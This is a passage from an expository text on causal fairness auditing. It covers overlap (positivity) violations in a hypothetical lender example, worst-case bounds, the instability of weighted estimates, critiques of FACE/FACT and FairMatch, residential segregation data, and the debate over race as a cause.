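Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025) point out in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* that the usual formula is undefined under a structural violation. In that case, m describes only what the lender would do if low-income applicants from group 0 existed.

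Labrecque shows the same problem with a hypothetical prenatal program that only specialist hospitals use. In a table of death rates with and without the program, we can fill every cell for the specialist hospitals under the assumptions of causal inference. For the other hospitals, the cells for death rates with the program stay empty because none of those hospitals uses it.

### Two lines through the same points

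An analyst could try to predict m from group 0's other approval rates, most simply with a straight line. Approval falls 27 points, from 92% in the high band to 65% in the middle one, so another 27-point drop gives 38%. The gap is then 7.7 points, and group 1 looks disadvantaged.

Logistic regression instead fits the line in log-odds. The odds of approval fall by a factor of 6.2, from 11.5 in the high band to 1.86 in the middle one. Another fall by the same factor gives odds of 0.30, or an approval rate of 23%. The gap is then −5.8 points, and group 1 looks favored.

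| Approval rate in group 0 | Low band | Middle band | High band | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | None | 65% | 92% | Unknown |
| Straight line | 38% | 65% | 92% | +7.7 points |
| Straight line in log-odds | 23% | 65% | 92% | −5.8 points |

Both lines fit the observed rates exactly, so we can't use a measure of fit to choose between them. Cross-validation doesn't help either, because it tests predictions only for people in the data.

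Imagine two lenders, one that would approve 38% of low-income applicants from group 0 and one that would approve 23%. If both treat every other applicant the same way and no low-income person from group 0 ever applies, their loan files will look the same however many years the auditor collects them. The gap is not identified because any method that uses only the files must give the same answer for both lenders, and so must be wrong about at least one.

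The analyst may have reasons to prefer one line. The log-odds line always predicts a rate between 0% and 100%. This is a general advantage, but it is no evidence about the low band. The straight line has some support from group 1, whose approval rates of 30%, 60% and 90% rise by equal steps. But using group 1's pattern for group 0 assumes that the lender responds to income in the same way for both groups, which is part of what the audit is meant to test.

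Even the choice of income scale changes the estimated gap. Both lines treat the bands as evenly spaced. If typical incomes in the bands were $20,000, $40,000 and $80,000, they would be evenly spaced in log income, since each is double the last, but not in dollars. A straight line in dollars would predict 51.5% for the low band and a gap of 19.8 points.

Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this argument in *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*. They assume that the covariates account for all confounding and that each group is present throughout some sizable region of covariate values, though perhaps not everywhere. An average effect is then identified exactly when the analyst's assumptions rule out every pair of outcome models that agree throughout such a region but have different overall averages. The lender's two lines are such a pair, so the average effect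 is not identified for an analyst who considers both lines possible.

Assuming a polynomial would be enough for identification in Cai and colleagues' setting, because a polynomial's values over a continuous range determine its values everywhere else. But the lender's two bands are only two points, and quadratics through them can take any value in the low band. Cai and colleagues also note that the data cannot test assumptions of this kind. An analyst can identify the gap by choosing a model, but that choice has to rest on knowledge from outside the files.

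### What the software fills in

Analysts often make this choice without noticing, because every standard method implicitly puts something in the empty cell.

| Method applied to the variant | Implied approval rate for low-income group 0 applicants | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting, dividing by the size of group 1 | 0% | −26.5 points |
| Straight line in log-odds | 23% | −5.8 points |
| Regression with one effect for group and one for each band | 35% | +4.6 points |
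| Straight line | 38% | +7.7 points |
| Nearest-neighbor matching, reusing group 0 applicants | 65% | +32.0 points |
| Weighting, dividing by the sum of the weights | 68% | +34.4 points |

The two weighting results differ only in the final divisor, because group 0's weights add up to 200 instead of 2,000. Dividing the weighted approvals by 2,000 treats the missing 1,800 as rejections. Dividing by 200 assumes the missing 1,800 would be approved at the same average rate as the group 0 applicants in the data, nearly all of whom have middle incomes. Matching does something similar by pairing each low-income applicant from group 1 with a middle-income applicant from group 0.

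The regression is probably the easiest to misread, since 4.6 points is a believable number. Its low-band term fits the approval rate of the 1,800 low-income applicants, so they contribute nothing to the estimated difference between groups. The 4.6 points come entirely from the other two bands, which contain 200 members of group 1, but the reported sample size would be 9,920. In Labrecque's example, the program makes no difference in specialist hospitals, so the regression estimate for all hospitals is zero. A reader would conclude that the program didn't work anywhere, although the data cover only one kind of hospital.

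### Worst-case bounds

Instead of guessing m, the auditor can report every gap that the data allow. An approval rate must lie between 0% and 100%. Putting these limits into the formula gives

−26.5 points ≤ gap ≤ 63.5 points.

The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind from 1989 onward. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) derives them for a survey in which some answers are missing. The population average is the average of the observed answers times their share, plus the average of the missing answers times their share. If every answer lies between 0 and 1, the average of the missing answers could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bounds on the population average are as wide as the missing share. In the variant, 90% of group 1 has no counterparts, so the bounds are 90 percentage points wide.

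*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that these are called worst-case bounds because they make no assumptions about the missing values. The auditor can't narrow them without adding an assumption, since each gap in the range corresponds to a possible value of m. At the lower end, the lender would reject every low-income applicant from group 0 while approving 30% of those from group 1. At the upper end, it would approve low-income members of group 0 more often than high-income ones. Both cases are hard to believe, but excluding them requires an assumption about how the lender behaves, even if it is a reasonable one.

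Manski's original bounds for treatment effects are even wider, because they are derived without assuming that people with the same covariates are comparable. At the lender, the outcomes that all 2,000 members of group 1 would have had in group 0 would count as unknown, and the gap could be anywhere from −33.3 to 66.7 points. The narrower bounds use group 0's observed rates where they exist and the limits of 0% and 100% elsewhere. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) presents these narrower bounds as an analogue of Manski's bounds for evaluating decision rules.

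Lee and Weidner (2021), in *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations*, consider it natural to use worst-case bounds where counterparts are missing and matching or weighting elsewhere, when it is clear where they are missing. In one of their examples, a sample of 100 people has a single covariate between 0 and 1 and no treated people below 0.58, so they suggest using the bounds below that point. With several covariates, it may be impossible to tell from the sample where overlap fails, and they develop other bounds for this case.

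The width depends heavily on the target population. Cui and Li (2025) prove in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* that a weighted average effect is identified if and only if people with scores of exactly 0 or 1 get no weight. Applying this condition to the variant gives the following results.

| Target population | Share without counterparts | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90% | Between −26.5 and 63.5 points |
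| Everyone | 18% | Between −3.5 and 14.6 points |
| Group 0 | None | 2.3 points |
| People who could be in either group | None | 4.6 points |

The last two gaps are identified because everyone in group 0 has counterparts in group 1. But they can't be used to assess a complaint from low-income members of group 1, because neither gap's population includes them.

Worst-case bounds are more useful when few people lack counterparts. If the lender kept the variant's approval rates but only 5% of group 1 had low incomes, with 85% in the middle band and 10% in the high one, the gap would be between 2.95 and 7.95 points. The auditor could then say that group 1 was disadvantaged without assuming anything about the missing rate. Susmann and colleagues emphasize that their bounds, unlike Manski's original ones, can exclude zero if the group without counterparts is small compared with the difference among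 everyone else.

The bounds also require an outcome with known limits. If the auditor compared loan sizes and the lender had no maximum, the average loan for low-income members of group 0 could be any amount, and so could the gap. Cui and Li therefore recommend switching to an average that is identified. Manski objects to that kind of switch when it replaces the question people care about with an easier one.

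Researchers have long disagreed about whether very wide bounds are worth reporting. The statistician William Cochran worked with such limits for incomplete surveys in the 1950s, but *A First Course in Causal Inference* recounts that he abandoned them because they were often so conservative. Manski thinks researchers should accept wide bounds as an accurate statement of what they know, and calls the alternative "wishful extrapolation" when it rests on assumptions that nobody can defend. Both views have merit for the variant. A regulator can learn almost nothing about the lender from a range of −26.5 to 63.5 points, but can learn that the sign of a reported 7.7 or −5.8 points depends on an assumption about people who are not in the data.

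### When there are a few counterparts

For the original lender, the 80 low-income applicants from group 0 supply the missing rate, 40%, so the 9.5-point gap is identified. But the estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on those 80 people.

The variance of a weighted approval rate is

Σ wᵢ² vᵢ / (Σ wᵢ)²,

where wᵢ is a person's weight and vᵢ is the variance of the decision on their application, equal to the approval rate in their band times one minus that rate. The weights enter as squares, so large ones do disproportionate damage. The 80 low-income applicants carry 90% of group 0's total weight but 99.9% of its squared weight. Their contribution to the variance is

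80 × 22.5² × 0.40 × 0.60 / 2,000² = 0.00243,

which corresponds to a standard error of 4.9 points. Adding the uncertainty from everyone else, including all of group 1, raises it only to 5.0. If group 0's 8,000 applicants had the same mix of incomes as group 1, the standard error would be 1.2 points.

One more approval among the 80 would have moved the gap by 1.1 points, while one more approval in group 0's high band would have moved it by about 0.0001 points. Matsouaka and Zhou (2020), in *Causal inference in absence of positivity*, warn that extreme weights can bias an estimate as well as inflate its variance, because they give a few people so much influence over it.

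The next table shows how the standard error grows as low-income applicants from group 0 become scarcer, assuming the lender would still approve 40% of them.

| Low-income applicants in group 0 | Propensity score in the low band | Weight of each | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.692 | 2.25 | 1.9 points |
| 80 | 0.957 | 22.5 | 5.0 points |
| 8 | 0.996 | 225 | 15.6 points |
| 1 | 0.999 | 1,800 | 44.1 points |
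| 0 | 1 | Undefined | Undefined |

With one such applicant, the estimate of m can only be 0% or 100%, depending on the lender's decision. The estimated gap is then −26.5 or 63.5 points, the two ends of the worst-case bounds.

The auditor might not see how unreliable this is, because software estimates each band's variance from the observed approval rate, and a rate of 0% or 100% gives an estimated variance of zero. A printout based on that one applicant could therefore show a gap of 63.5 points with a standard error of about 1 point. An analyst should be suspicious of any small standard error that comes with a very large weight.

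More data solves the original lender's problem but not the one in the variant. With a hundred times as many applications and the same mix of incomes, the original lender's standard error would fall from 5.0 points to 0.5. In the variant, the same increase would reduce the margin of error on each end of the bounds from about 2 points to 0.2, but the ends would still be 90 points apart.

The auditor can also target the data collection. Finding 240 more low-income applicants from group 0, perhaps in earlier years' files, would reduce the original lender's standard error to 2.7 points. About 25,000 more applications with the usual mix of incomes would be needed for the same reduction.

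Some statisticians use bounds even when the gap is identified. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) reports an interval in such cases to avoid relying on outcome estimates from regions with very little data. Susmann and colleagues let the analyst set a threshold for the propensity score and treat everyone beyond it as if they had no counterparts. This removes the noise from extreme weights but widens the range of possible gaps.

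Treating the low band as empty would be a bad choice at the original lender, because it would replace an ordinary confidence interval about 20 points wide with a range of more than 90 points. By the usual normal approximation, the bounds would be narrower than the confidence interval only if group 0 had three or fewer low-income applicants.

### Sex and income in the Adult data

*Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* shows how these problems can arise in a published fairness analysis. In that paper, Khademi and colleagues define two measures. Let Y(a) be the outcome a person would have as a member of the protected group and Y(a′) the outcome they would have as a member of the other. A decision procedure is "fair on average causal effect", or FACE, if

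E[Y(a) − Y(a′)] = 0

over the whole population. It is "fair on average causal effect on the treated", or FACT, if the same average is zero among members of the protected group. FACT therefore requires an estimate of how that group would have fared in the other one. This is the causal version of the lender's comparison at group 1's incomes, with the same potentially missing term.

Both measures assume positivity, which the paper writes as

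Pr(A = a | X = x) > 0 for all values of A,

where A is the protected attribute and X the covariates. This is the right condition, provided it holds at every x that occurs in the population. Khademi and colleagues then explain that in their setting it means "each value of the protected attribute has a non-zero probability". That is a much weaker requirement. Read literally, it says only that Pr(A = a) is above zero, so any dataset with some women and some men would satisfy it. The variant of the lender would also satisfy it, since 20% of its applicants belong to group 1, even though nobody from group 0 has a low income.

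*Testing for Causal Fairness* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also uses an overlap condition that may not involve real people. It requires the probability of an intervention on the protected attribute to be between 0 and 1, given a model and the other attributes. An analyst controls that intervention when changing the attribute in a model's input, so the condition can hold even if no real person matches the resulting input. The condition suits questions about how a model responds to altered inputs, but it doesn't establish that women and men with the same covariates exist.

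In the Adult data, Khademi and colleagues compared how often women and men earned more than $50,000, using 46,033 people and 45 covariates. Before matching, the average propensity scores of women and men differed by 3.35 standard deviations on the log-odds scale. If the scores on that scale were normally distributed with equal spread, the two distributions would share about 9% of their area.

The paper doesn't list the 45 covariates or mention removing the relationship column. The size of the difference suggests that "husband" and "wife" were still among the covariates. If so, dropping that column would have restored some of the overlap.

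Exact matching found no pairs. With 45 covariates, exact matches may be rare even between groups that overlap well, so this is weaker evidence of separation than it seems. Khademi and colleagues then used weighting for FACE and several kinds of approximate matching for FACT. An odds ratio below 1 in the table means women had lower odds of a high income than comparable men.

| Method | Women used | Men used | Score difference after matching | Odds ratio |
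|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting (FACE) | All | All | Not applicable | 0.34 |
| Nearest neighbor | 13,330 | 4,922 | 0.0009 | 0.53 |
| Nearest neighbor with a distance limit | 13,301 | 5,258 | 0.0714 | 0.52 |
| Covariate distance within a score limit | 13,301 | 5,838 | 0.0584 | 0.56 |
| Full matching | 13,330 | 15,320 | 0.0009 | 0.56 |

(Full matching sorts people into sets that each contain at least one woman and one man.)

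All five results are in the same direction, and Khademi and colleagues take them as evidence of discrimination against women. But the size of the disparity depends on the method. The odds ratio is 0.34 with weighting and 0.56 with full matching, which they prefer because it produces many matches with close scores.

Part of the change could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for full matching (0.45 to 0.71) lies almost entirely within the one for weighting (0.17 to 0.70). The weighted estimate is very imprecise for such a large dataset. Its standard error is 0.36 on the log-odds scale, compared with about 0.03 for an unadjusted comparison of women and men in that many records. Extreme weights are a likely cause, though adjusting for covariates that nearly determine sex would also increase the standard error.

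Khademi and colleagues stabilized the weights by multiplying each person's weight by their group's share of the data. This makes the weights smaller, but it multiplies every woman's weight by the same factor, so a woman who counted a thousand times as much as another before stabilization still does afterward.

The methods also apply to different groups of people. FACE averages over everyone, including men with no female counterparts, so a few unusual women have to represent those men in the weighting. FACT is defined for all women, but before matching, the analysts discarded both women and men whose scores were outside the range shared by the two groups. Full matching kept 28,650 people and left out 17,383, or 38% of the data. The paper doesn't describe the people left out. If many of the women among them were wives, the odds ratio of 0.56 would be weak evidence about married women, whose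 incomes may differ from men's for different reasons.

By contrast, the paper's other real dataset covers police stops in New York in 2014, where the groups' scores differed by 1.16 standard deviations before matching. Full matching kept 7,563 of the 7,593 people, so the matched estimate describes nearly everyone it was meant to describe, although the analysis may have other problems.

### Why balance after matching is not enough

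Nearest-neighbor matching reduced the difference in average scores from 3.35 to 0.0009, so the matched women and men had almost the same average score. Khademi and colleagues treat such a small difference as a sign that the matches are good enough to estimate FACT. But matching can achieve this by leaving out the people who are hard to match, and the balance measure then doesn't include them.

In the variant of the lender example, suppose the auditor discards the low band, where nobody from group 0 has the same score, and matches the remaining 200 members of group 1 to group 0 applicants in the same band. The difference in scores falls to exactly zero. The gap over the pairs is 4.7 points, which is a good estimate for those 200 people, but the other 1,800 members of group 1 still have no counterparts.

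People who stay in the comparison can also have equal scores but lack counterparts. In the housing example, an analyst who matched on the fitted score could pair all 40 salaried renters with self-employed homeowners and report no difference in scores, although every pair would differ in both housing and work. Khademi and colleagues did plot the distribution of each covariate, but their paper shows these plots only for three covariates in simulated data. Plots of one covariate at a time could also miss a combination such as salaried renters.

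The number of matched men can also be misleading. Nearest-neighbor matching matched 4,922 men to 13,330 women, so each man was used 2.7 times on average, and some more often. Full matching used 15,320 men, but when many men share a set with one woman, their combined weight equals hers. The distribution of the men's weights would show how many of them had much influence on the result.

The paper's simulation provides little reassurance because extrapolation could not cause errors in it. Khademi and colleagues generated 1,000 people with five covariates and made the outcome an exact weighted sum of those covariates, with no effect of group. They then analyzed the data with a regression that also assumed a weighted sum. Such a regression will find no group effect even if the groups barely overlap, because the line it extends into empty regions is the true one. The estimates were around 10⁻¹⁶,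 which is computer rounding error. A harder test would have fitted a straight-line regression to a curved outcome, so that extrapolating to people without counterparts could give a wrong answer.

Khademi and colleagues also tested how strong a hidden difference between matched women and men would have to be to overturn their findings. For full matching in the Adult dataset, the result held until the difference could multiply the odds of being a woman by 4.5. This test addresses the possibility that the covariates omit something important, but it provides no evidence about the people whom matching left out, because it uses only the matched sample.

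## What separation says about the groups and about discrimination

An auditor uses only groups and incomes, not lending decisions, to calculate propensity scores, so even real separation is not evidence that the lender is fair or unfair. Suppose the original lender had approved both groups at group 0's rates of 40%, 65% and 92%. Applicants with equal incomes would have had equal chances, although only 42.8% of group 1 would have got loans, compared with 89.1% of group 0. If the lender had instead rejected everyone in group 1, the propensity scores, the AUC and the overlap coefficient would have been the same.

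Separation is evidence only about the people who applied and their characteristics on file. Many low-income people from group 0 may live nearby but borrow elsewhere. If they do so because the lender advertises its small loans only in group 1's neighborhoods, the lender has helped create the separation, but nobody could tell that from the approvals.

### Incomparable people or likely victims

Researchers have interpreted a lack of counterparts in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues left two datasets out of their CFair analysis because they believed nobody in them had a counterpart, which treats such people as impossible to compare fairly. FairMatch treats them as the people most likely to suffer discrimination. *Whence Is A Model Fair?*, which introduced FairMatch, contains both views. It describes unmatched test cases as "essentially incomparable" when discussing how to test a model, but as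 potential victims of discrimination when explaining how to repair one.

Neither conclusion follows from the lack of counterparts. In the variant of the lender example, 30% of the 1,800 low-income applicants in group 1 are approved. They are at a disadvantage of 8 percentage points if the lender would approve 38% of similar applicants from group 0, but have an advantage of 7 points if it would approve 23%. Setting them aside as incomparable means that the more a group's circumstances differ from everyone else's, the fewer of its members an audit based on matching can protect.

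Some unmatched people have counterparts in the other group. One-to-one matching at the original lender leaves out 7,720 members of group 0 because their income bands contain more people from group 0 than from group 1. The lender approves 90% of them, so it is hard to see them as victims of discrimination.

### What FairMatch matches on

FairMatch has a testing step and a repair step. The testing step looks for test cases whose nearest neighbor belongs to the other group, and compares a model's predictions for the matched people. The evaluation used six datasets, with 70% of each for training and the rest for testing, and was repeated 20 times. In the Adult data, the favorable prediction is an income above $50,000.

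| Comparison | Share of test cases | Gap in favorable predictions | Gap in true positive rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By sex, everyone | 100% | 19 points | 23 points | 83% |
| By sex, matched | 19% | 0 | 3 points | 91% |
| By race, everyone | 100% | 8 points | 7 points | 83% |
| By race, matched | 19% | 0 | 1 point | 89% |

The researchers conclude that the method can identify the people a model treats without bias, and that the rest are more likely to face discrimination.

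FairMatch's published algorithm trains its "propensity" model to predict the outcome label, which in Adult is whether a person has a high income, rather than group membership. Its score is therefore probably not a propensity score in the usual sense. Two people with equal scores have the same predicted chance of a high income. If the model gives the favorable prediction whenever that chance exceeds 0.5, both get the same prediction, so matching on this score removes the gap in predictions by construction.

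Even a badly biased model would pass such a test. Suppose a lender's model gives middle-income applicants from group 1 a score of 0.40, the same as low-income applicants from group 0, and the lender refuses everyone below 0.50. Matching on the score would pair these applicants. The lender refuses both members of every pair, so the gap is zero, even though applicants from group 1 need higher incomes to get the same score.

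The results fit this explanation. Two measures that depend only on the predictions, the gap in favorable predictions and a measure based on the ratio of the two groups' rates, fell to zero in all eight of the paper's comparisons. Among measures that also depend on people's true outcomes, the gap in true positive rates grew in one comparison, and a measure that combines true and false positive rates grew in three. The paper also applies the model's decision threshold to the "propensity" scores, which makes sense only if those scores are predicted outcomes.

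There is some doubt about this because the printed algorithm calculates the scores and then searches for neighbors by the distance between whole records. But matching on covariates would be unlikely to produce a gap of zero all eight times. The 19% therefore does not reliably indicate how many women and men in Adult have counterparts, and the zero gap is not evidence that the model treats those people fairly.

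In the repair step, FairMatch adjusts the decision thresholds for unmatched people, searching for small shifts that make the two groups' average scores statistically indistinguishable. If the lender did this after ordinary one-to-one matching, it would equalize the average scores of 1,720 low-income members of group 1, 30% of whom it approves, and 7,720 mostly high-income members of group 0, 90% of whom it approves. The repair would remove the effect of income along with any unequal treatment.

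Starting from a logistic regression, the repair reduced the gap between races in COMPAS from 20 points to 3, while accuracy fell from 66% to 65%. In a Portuguese bank's marketing data, the gap between age groups stayed at 11 points and accuracy fell from 90% to 85%. A smaller gap after the repair doesn't show that the unmatched people faced discrimination before it, though a lender might reasonably choose such a policy to widen access to credit.

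The paper also suggests plotting how a fairness measure changes as the test set includes more unmatched people. This would work well with a score for group membership, and readers of an audit could then see how much of any gap comes from the unmatched people.

### Segregation as a structural violation

In the variant, nobody from group 0 has a low income because the example was built that way. Residential segregation can produce similar gaps in real data. Messer, Oakes and Mason (2010), in *Effects of Socioeconomic and Racial Residential Segregation on Preterm Birth*, tried to find out whether a neighborhood's poverty and its racial composition have separate effects on the risk of preterm birth. They studied 31,715 births to Black and White women in Durham and Wake counties, North Carolina, from 1999 to 2001.

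The researchers compared kinds of neighborhoods rather than protected groups, but they needed overlap for the same reason. To isolate the effect of racial composition, they needed equally poor neighborhoods with different shares of Black residents. They sorted each county's census tracts into quarters by deprivation (an index based on poverty, education, jobs and housing) and again by the share of Black residents. The table shows how many of Wake County's 105 tracts are in each of the 16 combinations.

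| Share of Black residents | Least deprived | Second quarter | Third quarter | Most deprived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 23 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Second quarter | 3 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Third quarter | 1 | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| Highest quarter | 0 | 2 | 4 | 20 |

No tract in Wake or Durham County was among both the wealthiest and the most heavily Black. One of Durham County's 53 tracts was among both the poorest and the whitest, and Wake County had none. Across the study area, the correlation between deprivation and the share of Black residents was 0.75.

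Even the occupied cells often held too little data. Messer and colleagues required at least two tracts in a cell, an average of 30 women per tract, and five early births at each of three levels of education. In Durham, 5 of the 16 cells met these conditions for White women and 6 for Black women. In Wake, 4 cells met them for White women and 8 for Black women.

They then fitted a standard regression, which produced an estimate for every cell, including empty ones. Wake had no tracts in both the wealthiest and most heavily Black groups. For Black women in that empty cell, the estimated odds of an early birth were 1.3 times those in the wealthiest and whitest tracts, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.5. For the poorest and most heavily Black tracts, of which there were 20, the ratio was 1.9, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.3. The two estimates look similarly precise. For White women, the upper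 limit of the interval was about 1.6 times the lower limit in both cells.

The regression can fill an empty cell because it assumes that deprivation and racial composition each multiply the odds by a fixed factor, whatever the value of the other. It estimates the factor for racial composition from tracts in other cells and applies it to the wealthiest tracts. If that factor differs between wealthy and poor neighborhoods, the estimate for the empty cell will be wrong.

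Messer and colleagues had expected the two counties to suit the study because fewer than one tract in ten was more than 80% Black. They warn that collecting more data from the same social structure probably wouldn't help much. Dividing neighborhoods into thirds instead of quarters might fill some cells, but it would also group together neighborhoods that differ more in poverty, just as merging the lender's low and middle income bands groups together a wider range of incomes.

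The violation is structural only for a particular population. Wealthy, mostly Black neighborhoods exist elsewhere in the United States, and an analyst could add data from them. The analyst would then have to assume that their residents' risks are a good guide to what would happen in Wake County, where people have sorted into neighborhoods under different conditions.

No rule kept these tracts from existing in 2000. Messer and colleagues attribute the pattern to a process of social allocation with a long history in American race relations. Separation can therefore be a sign of injustice, though usually by people other than the decision-maker being examined. Even then, the harm done by past discrimination is hard to measure. In the 1930s, a US federal agency graded neighborhoods from A to D on the safety of lending there. *Associations between historical redlining and birth outcomes* (2020),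 a study of California, warns that comparing the worst-graded areas with the best is useful for identifying present disparities but may not show how much the grading contributed to them. The neighborhoods already differed when the agency graded them.

### The dispute over race as a cause

An auditor who compares groups at equal income assumes that income is separate from group membership. Some philosophers and statisticians dispute this assumption for race. If income is part of what race consists of, a lack of people with similar incomes in the other group may mean that the auditor is asking the wrong question, rather than that the data are incomplete.

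In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that race cannot be a cause because a cause must be changeable. In 2011 James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying the effect of perceived race instead, which an experimenter can change by changing the name on a resume. In one well-known study, resumes with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names. This approach doesn't need real counterparts. An experimenter could send the variant's lender a low-income application that appears to come from group 0, even though no such person has ever applied.

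Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, object that race is partly made up of the traits such studies hold equal. In one of their examples, a prosecutor reads the files of a Black person and a White person, both arrested in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor would expect a Black arrestee there and be surprised by a White one, so the shared location doesn't mean the same thing in both files. On this view, we should expect race and neighborhood to separate people in similar ways, and an analyst who holds neighborhood equal removes part of what the study is about.

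*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem for causal models, which require that each variable can change independently of the others. If a name like Jamal is part of what makes up race, an experimenter can't change the name without changing race. The paper argues that studying perceived race instead leads to the same problem, because an employer's perception of race is just as closely tied to the perception of names and schooling.

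Weinberger's *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023) defends causal tests by arguing that an experimenter can change a signal of race without changing race itself. Mossé and colleagues reply that every trait bound up with race, including schooling and social position, would then have to count as a mere signal. That would leave race as little more than appearance and ancestry, the view that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

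Tolbert (2024), in *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, uses positivity to argue that it is reasonable to withhold judgment on whether race is a cause, which is a weaker claim than denying that it is one. Race is highly correlated with socioeconomic status, so people of different races with the same status may be too rare to compare. Some accounts also define race partly by the social ranking it helps to maintain, which may make equal status across races impossible by definition.

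However, a high correlation doesn't necessarily violate positivity. At the original lender, the correlation between having a low income and belonging to group 1 is 0.91, yet every income band contains both groups. Tolbert's objection is strong for Wake County's wealthiest neighborhoods but much weaker for a study that holds only age equal. The argument from definition would apply everywhere, but only if a low-status group could not, by definition, have high-status members. Leavitt points out that nearly all accounts of race tie membership to real or presumed descent. On those accounts, a wealthy person can still belong to a mostly poor group, though this is unusual.

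Mossé and colleagues try to keep both the causal model and the idea that race is made up of other traits. They ask us to imagine a bird trained to peck at anything red. In a detailed model, the cause of the pecking is a particular shade, such as crimson, and in a more general model it is redness. The models are compatible because every shade of red has the same effect. An experimenter can't change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade, but nobody would treat that as an objection to calling redness a cause.

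On this account, race belongs in the general model, while names, schools and neighborhoods belong in the detailed one. Changing an applicant's race means changing some of the traits that make it up. The general model is useful to the extent that different ways of making the change have similar effects, and they may not. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a resume might affect an employer differently from replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university.

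They respond to worries about atypical people by arguing that a comparison becomes impossible only when one of the populations is completely empty. Black graduates of mostly White schools may be few and atypical, but an auditor who believes that they should have the same job prospects as their White classmates has a good reason to compare the two. Choosing whom to compare is therefore a moral judgment as well as a statistical one. This argument supports a comparison with the original lender's 80 low-income applicants from group 0, however unusual they are, but it doesn't help in the variant, where there is nobody to compare.

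### Effects of race that let other traits vary

Leavitt argues that both sides of this dispute share a mistaken premise, which is that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. Imagine an experiment in which decision-makers read files at random. Let ȳ(z, v) be their average response to a file with race z and other traits v. The all-else-equal effect is

Σ ρ(v) [ȳ(1, v) − ȳ(0, v)],

where the researcher chooses one set of weights, ρ(v), for both races. The all-else-within-race effect is

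Σ q₁(v) ȳ(1, v) − Σ q₀(v) ȳ(0, v),

where q₁(v) and q₀(v) are separate sets of weights, usually reflecting how common each combination of traits is within each race. For example, the researcher might compare responses to Black arrestees from the neighborhoods where police usually arrest Black people with responses to White arrestees from the neighborhoods where they usually arrest White people.

Leavitt maintains that both effects are causal, because each compares how the same decision-makers would respond to different files. For the estimates to be unbiased, each file must be equally likely to reach any of the decision-makers. Race does not have to be independent of the other traits in the files. Leavitt shows that this independence, which researchers usually impose to avoid confounding, only determines which effect they estimate.

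Calculating the within-race effect does not require applicants to have counterparts in the other group. If loan officers would respond to files at the rates observed in the variant, and the weights matched each group's actual incomes, the effect would be 33.3% − 89.5%, or −56.2 points. The unknown approval rate for low-income members of group 0 has no weight because there are no such applicants. But this effect is the same as the variant's raw gap. To call all of it an effect of group membership, the auditor has to regard low income as part of what it means to belong to group 1 and assume that the loan files are comparable to a randomized experiment. Leavitt's results are for experiments, and the paper leaves observational data to future work.

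### Why no single weighting represents both groups

Leavitt also proves that the all-else-equal effect involves a tradeoff when groups barely overlap. For each group, choose a set of typical profiles that contains at least a share 1 − ε of its members. Suppose that the profiles typical of both groups contain less than 1 − ε of at least one group. Then no common weighting can do both of these things:

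- give weight only to profiles that are typical of both groups
- give weight to profiles that together contain at least 1 − ε of each group

A weighting that uses only profiles typical of both groups can't include more of either group than the full set of those profiles does, and that set already contains too little of one group.

In Leavitt's example, arrestees differ in whether police arrested them in a disadvantaged neighborhood and whether they have an extensive criminal record.

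| Profile | Black arrestees | White arrestees |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged neighborhood and extensive record | 60% | 5% |
| Disadvantaged neighborhood only | 20% | 20% |
| Extensive record only | 15% | 15% |
| Neither | 5% | 60% |

With ε at 0.10, the first three profiles are typical of Black arrestees because they contain 95% of that group, and the last three are typical of White arrestees. Only the middle two are typical of both groups, and they contain 35% of each. To represent 90% of Black arrestees, the researcher has to include the first profile, which only 5% of White arrestees have.

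Positivity holds in this example because every profile occurs in both groups. The tradeoff would therefore remain even with unlimited data or a perfectly randomized experiment. Sending invented applications to the variant's lender could show how the lender treats low-income people from group 0, but such applicants would still be unlike nearly everyone in that group.

The original lender is a more extreme case. If a group's typical profiles must cover at least 95% of its members, the low and middle income bands are typical of group 1, and the middle and high bands are typical of group 0. Only the middle band is typical of both, and it holds 9% of each group. The overlap weights described earlier give this band 59.9% of the total weight, so the gap of 6.3 points mainly describes people who are unusual in both groups.

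### A campaign experiment with two answers

Leavitt shows the difference between the two effects by reanalyzing a 2024 experiment by Zárate and colleagues on whether Hispanic Americans favor Hispanic politicians. Each participant read about a candidate called either Josh Martin, described as White, or Josué Martínez, described as Latino, and then heard a recorded speech. The speech was either entirely in English or included two sentences of Spanish, spoken with an American or a native accent. The same actor recorded every version. Participants then rated how much they trusted and liked the candidate, felt represented by him and were willing to vote for him, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score from 0 to 1.

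Leavitt used the two Spanish versions and took the weights from US House candidates who ran advertisements in Spanish between 2010 and 2018. Of these candidates, 96% of the 49 who were non-Hispanic White spoke with an American accent, and 83% of the 77 who were Hispanic had a native accent.

| Candidate | Average rating, American accent | Average rating, native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Martin | 0.49 | 0.63 |
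| Josué Martínez | 0.49 | 0.62 |

With each accent held equal, the candidates' ratings are almost the same. The all-else-equal effect is −0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.03. For the within-race effect, Martínez's average uses the accents of Hispanic candidates and Martin's uses those of White candidates:

(0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62) − (0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63) = 0.10.

The interval for this effect runs from 0.04 to 0.15. Leavitt concludes that participants favor Hispanic candidates, provided we count how such candidates usually speak as part of being Hispanic.

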